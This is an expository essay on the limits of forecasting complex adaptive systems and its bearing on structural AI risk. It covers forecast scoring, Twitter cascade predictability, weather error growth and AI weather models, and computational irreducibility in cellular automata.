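# Limits of prediction in complex adaptive systems and the forecasting of structural AI risk

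## Complex adaptive systems, structural AI risk and how forecasts are scored

A complex adaptive system has many interacting parts that change their behaviour in response to one another and to the whole. Economies, ecosystems, cities and immune systems are the usual examples. In *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems* (2006), the computer scientist John Holland attributed four features to such systems. The parts, which Holland called agents, act at the same time and send signals to one another. Each agent follows conditional rules, doing a certain thing if it receives a certain signal. Agents combine simple rules into larger routines, which they can reuse in new situations. They also change their rules over time, usually in ways that improve their performance.

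Road traffic is an everyday example of a complex adaptive system. Drivers brake when the car in front brakes, and thousands of them do this at once. Someone who sat in a jam on Monday may leave earlier or try another road on Tuesday, which changes the traffic for everyone else. Waves of stopping and starting can cause jams even without an accident or roadworks. A new road can even slow journeys across the whole network once drivers change their routes, an effect called Braess's paradox. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the limits of forecasting, counts both effects among the puzzles that the study of complex systems has solved.

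In a complex adaptive system, the rules change as the system adapts. A merely complicated system, such as a mechanical clock, has many parts, but they behave the same way every day, and someone who understands them can work out the whole. A chaotic system may have very few parts and fixed rules, yet small differences in its starting state grow until a long-range forecast is worthless. Holland thought that chaos matters only occasionally in adaptive systems, partly because the agents keep revising their information, much as weather forecasters feed new observations into their models. The Santa Fe Institute's *Prediction: how good can we get* (2016), a report on a workshop about the limits of prediction, also treats chaos as a fairly mild difficulty compared with evolution, adaptation and innovation. That ranking is a judgement by people who study adaptation, and neither source offers measurements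 to support it.

### Structural AI risk

How far such systems can be forecast has become a practical question for people who worry about artificial intelligence. Structural AI risk is the risk of harm from the way AI changes incentives, institutions and the balance of power. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) introduced the distinction between this kind of risk and the risks of accidents and misuse. An accident happens when a system behaves in a way nobody intended, such as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. Misuse is when someone uses a system for a bad purpose, such as faking a voice to commit fraud. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm.

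Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to look at earlier causes. Their example is the European railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one disputed reading of the war's origins, the railways helped cause it while working as their builders intended. AI could undermine nuclear deterrence in a similar way. If better sensing and data processing made a state fear that a rival could find its missiles and submarines, that state would be under pressure to escalate early in a crisis, even if no AI system was used in the fighting. The test for a structural risk is whether the danger would fall much if one person or firm behaved better. Where it would not, Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare the situation to an avalanche, for which it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

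Institutions also influence AI. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an over-sensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. An accident can therefore have structural causes. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) use a newer division into misuse, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that people did not want) and systemic risk, and they also warn that most real cases will mix the categories. Their systemic risks include mass unemployment and the concentration of power, which are close to gradual disempowerment, the thesis that replacing people with AI step by step could erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state.

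Claims about structural AI risk are claims about a complex adaptive system, because firms, workers, voters and governments respond to AI and then to each other's responses. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concede that the impact of technological change is very hard to predict. Whether this difficulty rules out forecasting structural risk depends on the kind of prediction being made.

### Kinds of forecast

A Friday drive home can illustrate four kinds of forecast. A point prediction names one outcome, value or date, such as a drive of 42 minutes. A probability distribution assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes, such as a 70% chance of a drive between 35 and 50 minutes and a 10% chance of more than an hour. A pattern prediction gives the kind or direction of outcome without its details or exact time, for instance that Fridays will be slower than Tuesdays and that jams will tend to form before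 the bridge. The economist Friedrich Hayek held that the study of society can often offer only pattern predictions. A conditional forecast states what will happen if someone does or does not take a given action, for instance that closing the bridge will add 20 minutes.

A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, such as a flood that shuts the bridge for a month. Planners use it to prepare, without claiming that it will occur. A nowcast estimates the present or very recent state from data that arrive sooner than official figures. For example, signals from drivers' phones show how full the road is long before the highway agency publishes its counts. These kinds of statement can fail in different ways. A point prediction is right or wrong, within some tolerance. Nobody can check a conditional forecast directly if its condition is never met, and a scenario that never happens may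 still have been worth preparing for.

Several of them depend on coarse-graining, which means describing a system by averages or large-scale features and dropping fine detail. A traffic engineer, for example, counts cars per hour and ignores who is in them. This often helps because individual quirks partly cancel out, but the dropped detail may be what somebody needed to know. Xu and colleagues point out that one can sometimes establish the overall statistical law by which a system responds to a stimulus and still be unable to say how strongly it will respond to the next one.

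### Scoring a forecast

A forecast's lead time is the time between making it and the moment it refers to. Accuracy usually falls as lead time grows, and at some point a forecast stops being useful for a given purpose. Xu and colleagues give the hypothetical example of farmers who need weather forecasts that are right 80% of the time. If forecasts meet that standard only up to ten days ahead, monthly forecasts are no use to those farmers.

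Accuracy alone can mislead. Anyone can forecast "no rain tomorrow" in a desert and nearly always be right. Forecasters therefore compare a forecast with a baseline, a simple rule such as the historical average or no change. Skill is how much better the forecast does than the baseline, and a common way to express it is

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of the baseline).

Forecasts can be scored against a baseline, so that a perfect forecast scores 1, one that only matches the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Researchers in the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, which used such a scale, tried to predict how American teenagers were faring at 15 from a survey that had followed more than 4,200 families since the children's birth. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that the baseline was the average in the training data and that the best scores were 0.23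 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for lay-offs.

How much a model seems to improve prediction depends on the baseline it is compared with. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 147 researchers predicted which Dutch residents would have a child within three years. Models were judged by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards both finding the people who had a child and avoiding false alarms. The best model built on survey answers scored 0.76, three times the score of a baseline that used age, partnership and a few similar facts (0.25). It scored 19% higher than a baseline that used only what people had said about wanting children (0.64), and most of the submitted models failed to beat that second baseline.

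The standard measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8, for example, scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

- If it happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- If it does not happen, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

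A single Brier score of 0.64 for a forecast of 0.8 does not show that the forecaster was wrong, since events with a probability of 0.8 should fail to occur one time in five. Judging that requires a run of forecasts. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, so a calibrated forecaster's 0.8s come true about 80% of the time. The average score on those forecasts is then 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, compared with 0.25 for somebody who always says 0.5.

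A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still have no skill. If it rains on 80% of days, a person who forecasts an 80% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but adds nothing to the historical average. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) argues mathematically that at lead times where present information has little bearing on the outcome, even the best possible forecast scores barely better than the long-run frequencies, and a more elaborate model cannot help.

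### Ignorance and chance

A forecast can score poorly because the forecaster lacked data or a good model, which statisticians call epistemic error, or because the outcome depended on chance that no data would have removed, which they call aleatoric error. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to separate the two in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* by studying how far posts spread on Twitter.

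They treated the success of a post as a mixture of "skill", meaning any stable quality of the post or its author, and luck. (This is skill in the sporting sense, not the forecaster's.) Let F be the share of the variation in success that remains among posts of equal quality. Then

F = (variance of success once quality is known) ÷ (total variance of success) = 1 − R²,

where R² is the share of variance that a perfect model would explain. In a world of pure skill F is 0 and the model predicts everything. In a world of pure luck F is 1 and knowing the quality is useless. If the total variance were 100 and posts of equal quality still varied by 60, F would be 0.6 and no model could get past an R² of 0.4.

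Martin and colleagues used 852 million tweets from February 2015 that linked to popular websites, training their models on the first three weeks and testing them on the last. Facts about the content alone explained less than 5% of the variance in the number of retweets. Basic facts about the author, such as the number of followers, brought R², the share of variance explained, close to 0.2. Adding the author's past success raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 on the subset of tweets with complete information, and no model did better. Past success alone did almost as well as all the features together.

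Martin and colleagues took this plateau as a sign that much of the remainder was luck. That inference is weak on its own, because a plateau may only mean that the available measurements overlap, and they admitted that better features might turn up. So they also built an artificial Twitter of 7 million accounts, in which each account that shared a post passed it to each neighbour with a fixed probability, and ran 8 billion cascades. They knew the quality of every post exactly, and with identical posts and realistic settings, the ceiling on R² was 0.93. When quality varied by just 15% around its average, the ceiling fell to 0.60 even though the modeller still knew each post's quality, probably because the better posts spread further and more erratically. R² was also sensitive to small errors in the modeller's estimate of quality. With identical posts, raising the typical error from 20% to 30%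 cut R² from 0.8 to below 0.6. The exact figures apply to a very simple model of contagion, but the sensitivity is more interesting because nobody knows the quality of a real post to within 20%.

These forecasts were all made before the process started. Many studies that report better results use what Martin and colleagues call "peeking", which means observing the early stages and predicting the rest. A film's opening weekend predicts its total takings well, but it comes too late to improve the film. *Predictability of Popularity* (Shulman, Sharma and Cosley, 2016) used data on the first five people to adopt an item to predict whether it would end up in the more popular half. The predictions were right up to 83% of the time on Twitter, where guessing would give 50%. Most of that accuracy came from the speed of the first few adoptions. Among items that had started equally fast, accuracy dropped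 below 65%.

Early data may also include part of the outcome being predicted. In the Bluesky threads that Sahu, Qi and colleagues (2026) assembled for *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction*, nearly 23% of the eventual posts had appeared within 20 minutes. Using early data is still legitimate, and it may be enough for someone who wants a warning of harm rather than an explanation of how to succeed, provided that the early stage leaves enough time to act.

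Yan and Rahal (2025) argue in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that such results cannot establish an upper limit on predictability. In their view, an error is "irreducible" only relative to the information available. The model may have the wrong form, and its inputs or the outcome may be missing or badly measured. Researchers can't tell how much of the remaining error is due to chance until they have removed all of these other errors, and they can't know when they have. The amount of chance also depends on the question. It is easier to predict whether somebody will have a child than when, and easier to predict a vote at the next election than one three elections away.

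This objection succeeds against the Twitter data. It also has some force against the simulation, where the ceiling is exact only because Martin and colleagues built randomness into the model. A real follower's decision to share a post may depend on what they read a minute earlier, which a platform could in principle record. But the objection does not make anything more predictable today, because a forecaster can only use information that somebody can obtain before the event.

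Sivak and colleagues, whose large team includes both Yan and Rahal, reach a similar compromise. They simulated the chance involved in conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure, and estimated that the highest F1 possible with the survey data was between 0.86 and 0.94. The best model achieved 0.76. They acknowledge that some of what they treat as chance may be due to things we don't know, but removing it would require data on events inside cells that will probably never be available.

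More data of the same kind may not help either. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a small example. A hidden coin toss fixes the outcome in situation B, but every observation comes from situation A, where the coin has no influence. The uncertainty about B is entirely due to missing knowledge, yet no amount of data from A reduces it, whereas a single observation from B would remove it. Forecasts of institutions under AI may have the same problem wherever all the records date from before the change.

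Researchers can rarely measure directly how a person responds to what friends are sharing, but they can measure this in an AI agent by asking it the same question many times. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, asked agents built on a language model whether they would share a political post, 200 times for each combination of how many contacts an agent had and how many of them had shared it. From the answers they predicted how far posts would spread through networks of 1,000 such agents, including the point at which a small start grows into a large cascade. Predictions that used only the fraction of contacts sharing were wrong, because an agent with 2 of its 10 contacts sharing almost never joined in, while one with 20 of 100 did so far more often. The agents all ran the same small model and had no memory, so they did not learn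 from their interactions.

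## Weather forecasts: how small errors grow

Weather is a good example for studying the growth of small errors separately from the effects of adaptation, because air does not learn. A computer forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's present state, called the analysis. The computer uses the equations of fluid motion to calculate the state a few minutes later, and repeats this step until it reaches the day being forecast. The analysis is never exact, since weather stations, balloons and satellites leave gaps. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, even errors too small for any instrument to detect eventually grow large enough to spoil the forecast, a property called sensitivity to initial conditions.

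### Doubling times

If small errors double in a constant time T, an initial error e0 grows after t days to

e(t) = e0 × 2^(t/T).

Suppose the wind speeds in the analysis are off by 1 metre per second, errors double every three days, and a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches 8 metres per second. The error is 2 metres per second after three days, 4 after six and 8 after nine, so the forecast is useful for nine days. Halving the initial error adds one doubling time, or three days. Cutting it tenfold adds only about 3.3 doubling times (since 2^3.3 is about 10), or ten days, and another tenfold cut adds another ten. The improvements become much harder to achieve, but this formula sets no final limit, so someone who could keep refining the analysis could forecast as far ahead as they liked.

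Meteorologists estimate T by running a model twice from slightly different starting points. In *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, Lorenz (1982) recounted how the estimates had changed. A 1965 model that described the whole atmosphere with 28 numbers gave four days, larger models gave five days in 1966, and a more realistic model gave three days in 1969.

Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist who had built the 28-number model, then found a cheap way to repeat the exercise. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) was issuing forecasts for one to ten days ahead every day. For any date there was thus a forecast made one day before and another made two days before, and the gap between them could stand in for a small error. Lorenz followed such gaps through 100 days of the winter of 1980–81, using the height at which air pressure falls to 500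 millibars. The smallest gap, 25 metres, took about 3.5 days to double. Larger gaps grew more slowly and levelled off at about 110 metres, when the two forecasts had no more in common than forecasts picked at random. Lorenz described this with

dE/dt = aE − bE²,

where E is the error, the first term produces the doubling and the second one stops it. The best fit gave a doubling time of 2.4 days for very small errors.

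### Where the two weeks came from

The two-week limit on weather forecasts came from a calculation of this kind. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, though people often credit it to Lorenz. According to *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* (2024), Charney's group extrapolated the limit from the five-day error-doubling time of a single early model, and it is better described as a hypothesis.

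With a doubling time of five days, errors grow about sevenfold in two weeks. Halving the initial error would have moved the limit from two weeks to 19 days, so this calculation could not establish a fixed limit. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) lists early estimates of the limit as 7 days from 1957, 10 days from 1967 and about 14 days from Lorenz's work of 1969. In an early experiment recalled in *Early history of global atmospheric and climate modeling at NCAR*, the error levelled off only after three to four weeks.

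### Errors that climb from small scales

Lorenz's 1969 paper gave a much stronger reason to expect a limit. Palmer (2024) explains in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* that Lorenz's more famous 1963 model had only three equations and could not represent how large and small movements of air interact. The 1969 results concern that interaction, and the butterfly image comes from Lorenz's 1972 talk about them.

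Errors in the position of a large low-pressure system double about every three days. Errors in the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the eddies inside the clouds faster still. *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) gives a doubling time of five days in models of the large-scale circulation and a few minutes for structures the size of a thunderstorm, so a doubling time means little without a scale. Errors also spread from small scales to larger ones, because eddies disturb clouds and clouds disturb the weather system around them. Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, estimated that errors at the smallest scales reach their full size within a fraction of a day. After a day or so they produce errors of about one degree and one metre per second in the large-scale weather, which then double every three days. Even perfect knowledge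 of the large-scale weather would therefore delay these errors by only about a day.

Palmer shows with a geometric series why endless refinement does not help. Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes, about 10 km across in the best global models of 2024, and treat the air inside each box as uniform. Suppose that such a model gives good forecasts for seven days, and that a bigger computer allows boxes half the size. The newly visible scales have errors that grow twice as fast, so they add only half as much time, 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days. With infinitely many halvings the range is

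7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 7 × 2 = 14 days.

The total depends on how much faster errors grow at each smaller scale. If each halving added a fraction r of the time the previous one did, the total would be 7 ÷ (1 − r) days. An r of 0.8 would give 35 days. If r were 1, errors would grow equally fast at all scales, the range would have no limit, and the simple doubling formula would hold.

In the real atmosphere, r depends on how energy is divided between large and small movements. In Lorenz's model, a finite limit appears only if the small scales have enough energy. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* reports the main objection to that model, which is that it combined equations for a two-dimensional fluid with an energy distribution typical of three-dimensional turbulence. Lorenz also proposed that two nearly identical states become as different as random ones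 within a finite time "which cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". Palmer noted in 2024 that nobody knew whether the exact equations of fluid motion have this property.

### A modern estimate

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, tested the idea with the 9-km model that ECMWF was using for its daily forecasts. They chose six starting dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016, and ran the model ten times from each with slightly different analyses. The differences were as large as the real uncertainty in the analysis in one set of runs, and a tenth of that in the other. Since all the runs used the same model, the experiment measured what a forecaster with a perfect model could achieve.

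With realistic errors, the runs differed as much as randomly chosen weather states after 10 to 12 days. With errors a tenth of the size, this took 14 to 15 days. At Lorenz's doubling time of 2.4 days, a tenfold cut should have added eight days, but it added only three to five, because the smaller errors grew so fast at first that they reached the size of today's errors within three or four days. One of these runs forecast, 15 days ahead, slightly mild weather in northern Europe and extreme cold across most of the United States. In reality, northern Europe had the cold spell, and most of the United States was close to normal.

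Zhang and colleagues fitted the growth with a variant of Lorenz's equation,

dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε),

where ε is the error as a share of its maximum. The αε term is the ordinary doubling. The β term represents errors arriving from small scales such as storm clouds, and it does not depend on ε, so the error grows at a rate of at least β however good the analysis is. When they started the fitted curve from an error of one ten-billionth, it was almost the same as the curve for the tenfold cut. The limit also depended on size. It was under three days for features smaller than 200 km, under five days below 400 km and under ten days below 1,000 km.

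The experiments covered only six starting dates in two seasons, although a single pair of runs with a different 3-km model gave similar results. According to *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020), the meteorologists Žagar and Szunyogh questioned both the method and the experiments. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that most of the initial error in simulations of two winter storms was at the largest scales. This suggests that errors spreading up from tiny eddies may often matter less than errors in the large-scale weather pattern. If so, better observations of large weather systems could improve forecasts more than the butterfly effect implies.

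### How good forecasts have become

The usual measure of a global forecast is the anomaly correlation, which compares the predicted departures from normal conditions with the observed ones. It is 1 for a perfect forecast and falls as lead time grows, and forecasters generally consider a forecast no longer useful once it drops below 0.6. Zhang and colleagues put the useful range of ECMWF forecasts at around 10 days, up from 7 days thirty years earlier. This roughly matches Lorenz's 1982 suggestion that ten-day forecasts could become as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time. Forecasts of hurricane tracks have improved even more. For Atlantic storms, the average five-day error in 2016 was smaller than the average two-day error in 1990.

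Those gains came from faster computers, better physics and more satellite data. The newest ones come from AI models, which do not solve the equations. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how a neural network is trained on about 40 years of reconstructed past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere 6 to 24 hours ahead. Feeding its output back in produces a longer forecast. Such models now beat the best physics-based ones on many common measures, using a tiny fraction of the computing power.

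Hurricanes are the most visible example. According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), its WeatherNext model can give an extra day of warning. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reported in September that the model had predicted storm tracks better than any other publicly available guidance that year, in both the Atlantic and the Pacific, and better than the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center. In early October, Hurricane Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) recounts that conventional models first forecast a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model forecast one towards the western Florida Panhandle from the beginning. A correct forecast for one storm could be luck, so Lowry's comparison over many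 storms is better evidence. That evidence is about DeepMind's model in particular, since Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, found that other AI models differ widely in quality.

### From one path to many

Forecasters can't know which path the atmosphere will take, but they can find out how far the possible paths diverge. They run the same model many times, typically 50, from slightly different versions of the analysis, and call the set of runs an ensemble. If 35 of the 50 runs bring rain to a town on Saturday, the chance of rain is about 70%. Forecasters can check whether that figure is calibrated by counting how often it rains over many such Saturdays.

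The spread of the runs also shows how much to trust a given day's forecast. The runs stay close together for a long time on some days and scatter almost at once on others, so the two-week limit is only an average. Many models also add random numbers to their formulas for clouds and other processes too small to calculate, because, as Palmer argues, the small scales have no single predictable effect on the large ones.

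A probability is enough for many decisions. Palmer describes how relief agencies used to wait for a disaster before sending food, medicine and shelter, because single forecasts were too unreliable. Now they choose a threshold in advance and send supplies when the forecast probability exceeds it. Suppose sending supplies early costs $100,000 and would prevent $500,000 of harm in a flood. Sending them is worthwhile on average whenever the probability of a flood is above 20%, even though the agency will often send supplies for floods that never come.

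Ensembles also extend the range of forecasts, because averaging the runs cancels some of their random errors. Vonich and Hakim cite an estimate that these averaged forecasts have skill out to about 23 days. Beyond that, forecasters have to ask less detailed questions. Lorenz pointed out in 1975 that an unusually warm or cold sea surface changes slowly, so forecasters might use it to predict something about a coming season's average weather even when they can't predict the weather on a given day. He distinguished this from asking how the climate would change if carbon dioxide doubled, which is a conditional forecast and doesn't require predicting the order in which weather will occur.

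### Is the limit real?

Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model, to make forecasts from two starting times on every day of 2020, 732 in all. They compared each forecast with the actual weather, calculated how small changes to the starting conditions would have reduced the error, made those changes and reran the forecast, repeating the process many times. This reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every forecast. In a subset of 61 forecasts tuned over 32 days, skill was still detectable after 33 days, and the anomaly correlation stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days.

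They used the actual outcome to find these starting conditions, so nobody could have made the forecasts at the time. The corrections were also mostly specific to each day. Applying the average correction to every forecast reduced the error by only 1–2%.

The result still matters for the theory, because if small-scale errors ruined every forecast after two weeks, no starting conditions would work for a month. Vonich and Hakim conclude that small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large-scale weather. There is some evidence that their changes corrected real errors in the analysis. The changes were about as large as typical analysis errors, and on average they strengthened the tropical circulation, which balloon measurements suggest the analysis understates. But when they gave the same starting conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by only 21%, compared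 with 62% in GraphCast. Part of the improvement must therefore have come from compensating for GraphCast's faults, although Pangu-Weather could also use only some of the corrected data.

A bigger problem is that AI models may lack the process thought to cause the limit. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig shrank the initial errors a thousandfold. The tiny errors grew rapidly in physics-based models, as Lorenz's argument implies, but not in the AI model Pangu-Weather.

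Hassanzadeh and colleagues traced this to coarse-grained training data, which leave out small, fast movements of air. A network can therefore learn the average effect of these movements on the large-scale weather without learning how errors in them spread. The researchers tested this explanation by training networks of identical design on data of varying completeness from a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. In networks trained on complete data, tiny errors grew explosively, much as they do in the toy atmosphere, and the forecasts were about seven times worse.

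Something similar happened with real weather in Pangu-Weather, which comes in four versions with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. As the step shrank from 24 hours to one, the growth of small errors became more like that in physics-based models, and the period over which forecasts remained skilful fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not call this the real butterfly effect, because even the hourly data are far too coarse to contain it. The drop may also have a simpler cause, since the one-hour version needs 24 steps to cover a day and each step can add a new error, so the toy atmosphere provides clearer evidence.

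Leaving out detail can therefore make a forecast better, at least for large-scale weather. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues suspect that the missing detail could be one reason AI models do poorly on extremes with no precedent in their records. Their result also weakens the case that the atmosphere can be predicted 30 days ahead. GraphCast may stay accurate for a month because its training data left out the eddies that would disrupt the real weather. Vonich and Hakim instead take GraphCast's accuracy without the eddies as a sign that the eddies matter little. They suggest running their corrected starting conditions in a physics-based model, which would help to decide between these explanations.

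### Why weather is a favourable case

Even a ten-day range depends heavily on conditions that forecasters in other fields rarely have. The laws of fluid motion do not change, so records of a storm from 1985 are still useful for predicting the next one. Forecasters also find out quickly whether they were right. ECMWF issues ten-day forecasts every day and can score each of them within ten days, whereas someone who forecasts wars or financial crises may wait a lifetime for a few dozen outcomes. Finally, forecasts do not affect the weather. A hurricane warning may empty a stretch of coast without changing the storm's path, whereas a report of a traffic jam can change the traffic because drivers take another road.

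## Cellular automata: when a simulation has no shortcut

Weather forecasters never know the exact state of the atmosphere, so it is hard to tell how much of their difficulty comes from the calculation itself. Cellular automata isolate the difficulty of the calculation. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all change at once according to one fixed rule. Someone forecasting an automaton knows the rule and the starting state exactly, and chance plays no part.

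In an elementary cellular automaton, the simplest kind, each cell in a row is white (0) or black (1), and its next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations, from 111 down to 000, and a rule gives an output for each, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Gershenson (2011), in *Facing Complexity*, counts only 88 that behave differently. Each rule is named after the number its eight outputs form when read in that order as binary, so Rule 30 has the outputs 00011110.

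### Rules with and without a known shortcut

Under Rule 254, a cell is black at the next step if it or either of its neighbors is black now. A single black cell therefore grows into a solid triangle, with each row one cell wider on each side than the row before. Since the row after n steps has 2n + 1 black cells, we can calculate that there will be 2,000,001 after a million steps without running the automaton.

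Under Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. Rule 30 is only slightly more complicated. If a cell and its right neighbour are both white, the cell takes the colour of its left neighbour, and otherwise it takes the opposite colour. These are the first rows from a single black cell:

| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|:--:|:--:|:--:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 |
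| 2 | 1 0 0 0 1 | 1 1 0 0 1 |
| 3 | 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 | 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 |
| 4 | 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 | 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 |

Rule 90 has a shortcut. Over two steps, a cell's original colour affects its new colour twice, once through each neighbour, and the two effects cancel. Its colour after two steps therefore depends only on the cells two places away on either side. Its colour after four steps depends only on the cells four places away, and so on for every power of 2. A million is the sum of seven powers of 2 (524,288 + 262,144 + 131,072 + 65,536 + 16,384 + 512 + 64), so seven jumps of these sizes replace a million single steps.

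Nobody knows a comparable trick for Rule 30. Finding the centre cell after n steps by running the rule takes about n² cell updates, or about a trillion for a million steps. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), the physicist Stephen Wolfram offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about the centre column: whether it ever starts repeating, whether black and white are equally common in the long run, and whether finding the nth cell always takes at least on the order of n operations. The first billion cells show no repetition, and Wolfram had tried statistical tests and neural networks without finding a way to predict the column. All three questions were still open in October 2026, according to *Rule 30*, a page on the amateur research site Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler.

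### Irreducibility and chaos

A process is computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome substantially faster than running it. The motion of an idealised planet is reducible, because a formula gives its position on any date. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram argued that scientists had wrongly assumed they could find such a formula for almost any system once they knew its underlying rules.

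Unlike chaos, irreducibility makes prediction take a lot of computation even when the forecaster knows the starting state exactly. Rule 90 shows that a system can be chaotic without being irreducible. An error in one starting cell reaches cells a million places away after a million steps, but a forecaster who has the starting row right can still compute the correct result in seven jumps.

### What is proved about Rule 110

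Under Rule 110, a white cell turns black if its right neighbour is black, and a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black. Matthew Cook proved that this rule can carry out any computation that a Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory) can. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) explains how to encode the machine and its data in a starting row that has a central pattern between two repeating ones.

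Alan Turing showed that no method can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. *Threshold-based Network Structural Dynamics* (2021) explains that in Cook's construction, Rule 110 settles into endless repetition if the encoded program stops. Whether Rule 110 will settle down is therefore undecidable, meaning that no method can answer the question for every starting row. Wolfram adds that no predictor can systematically reach the outcome faster than a system of this kind, because the system can simulate any predictor, and the predictor would then have to run faster than itself.

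Undecidability, however, concerns what happens over unlimited time, and anyone can find the state after a million steps by running the rule. The proof also covers all possible starting rows together. Wolfram pointed out in 2019 that it does not establish how hard any particular row is to predict.

According to *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009), Neary and Woods proved that predicting Rule 110 over a limited number of steps is P-complete. *Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness* explains that if many processors working together could solve one P-complete problem very quickly, they could do the same for every problem that an ordinary computer solves in reasonable time. Most computer scientists doubt that this is possible, but nobody has proved it impossible. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) concludes that a forecaster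 of Rule 110 must simulate every step in sequence, which is more than these proofs establish. P-completeness is evidence against very large speedups, but moderate ones may still exist.

Among the 256 elementary rules, only Rule 110 and three simple transformations of it have been proven universal. Wolfram strongly suspects that Rule 30 and the vast majority of complex-looking systems in nature are irreducible. Both claims are conjectures, and how complex a system looks is a poor guide to whether it is irreducible. *Complexity of Fungal Automaton Prediction* (2026) examines a rule by which cells join the majority around them and never change back. The rule is easy to predict in a single row of cells, but one way of extending it to a grid makes prediction P-complete.

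Failure to find a shortcut is also only weak evidence that none exists. Until the 1990s, mathematicians assumed that nobody could calculate a distant digit of π without first calculating all the earlier ones, but in 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to do it. Stronger evidence is available only for very small programs. For *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation*, Wolfram ran all 4,096 Turing machines with two internal states and two symbols. For eight of the functions they computed, even the fastest of these machines needed about 2n² steps on an input of n digits, though a larger machine might be faster.

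### How coarse-graining can restore a shortcut

The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, asked whether a forecaster who gives up fine detail can get a shortcut in return. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and summarised each block as one coarse cell. Then they looked for a second rule that would act on the coarse cells, taking one step for every N steps of the original. They required an exact match:

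summary of (original rule run for N × t steps) = coarse rule run for t steps on (summary of the start).

To test a summary, they took every possible set of three neighbouring blocks, ran the original rule for N steps and summarised the new middle block. If two sets had the same summaries before the run, their middle blocks had to have the same summary afterwards. If even one pair failed, the summary had left out information that affected later summaries, and they tried another summary or block size.

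Rule 146, which produces random-looking patterns, passes this test with blocks of three cells. The coarse cell is black only if all three cells are black. Under Rule 146, three black cells in a row can come only from five black cells in a row one step earlier, those five only from seven, and those seven only from nine. After three steps, which make one coarse step, a coarse cell is therefore black only if it and both its neighbours were black before. The coarse cells thus follow Rule 128, one of the simplest rules. A run of ten black coarse cells between white ones loses one cell at each end per coarse step and disappears after five coarse steps.

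The forecast is exact but gives little information. In a random starting row, one block in eight is entirely black. After one coarse step, only one in 512 is. Soon the coarse forecast is white almost everywhere, while the individual cells of Rule 146 keep changing in a complicated way.

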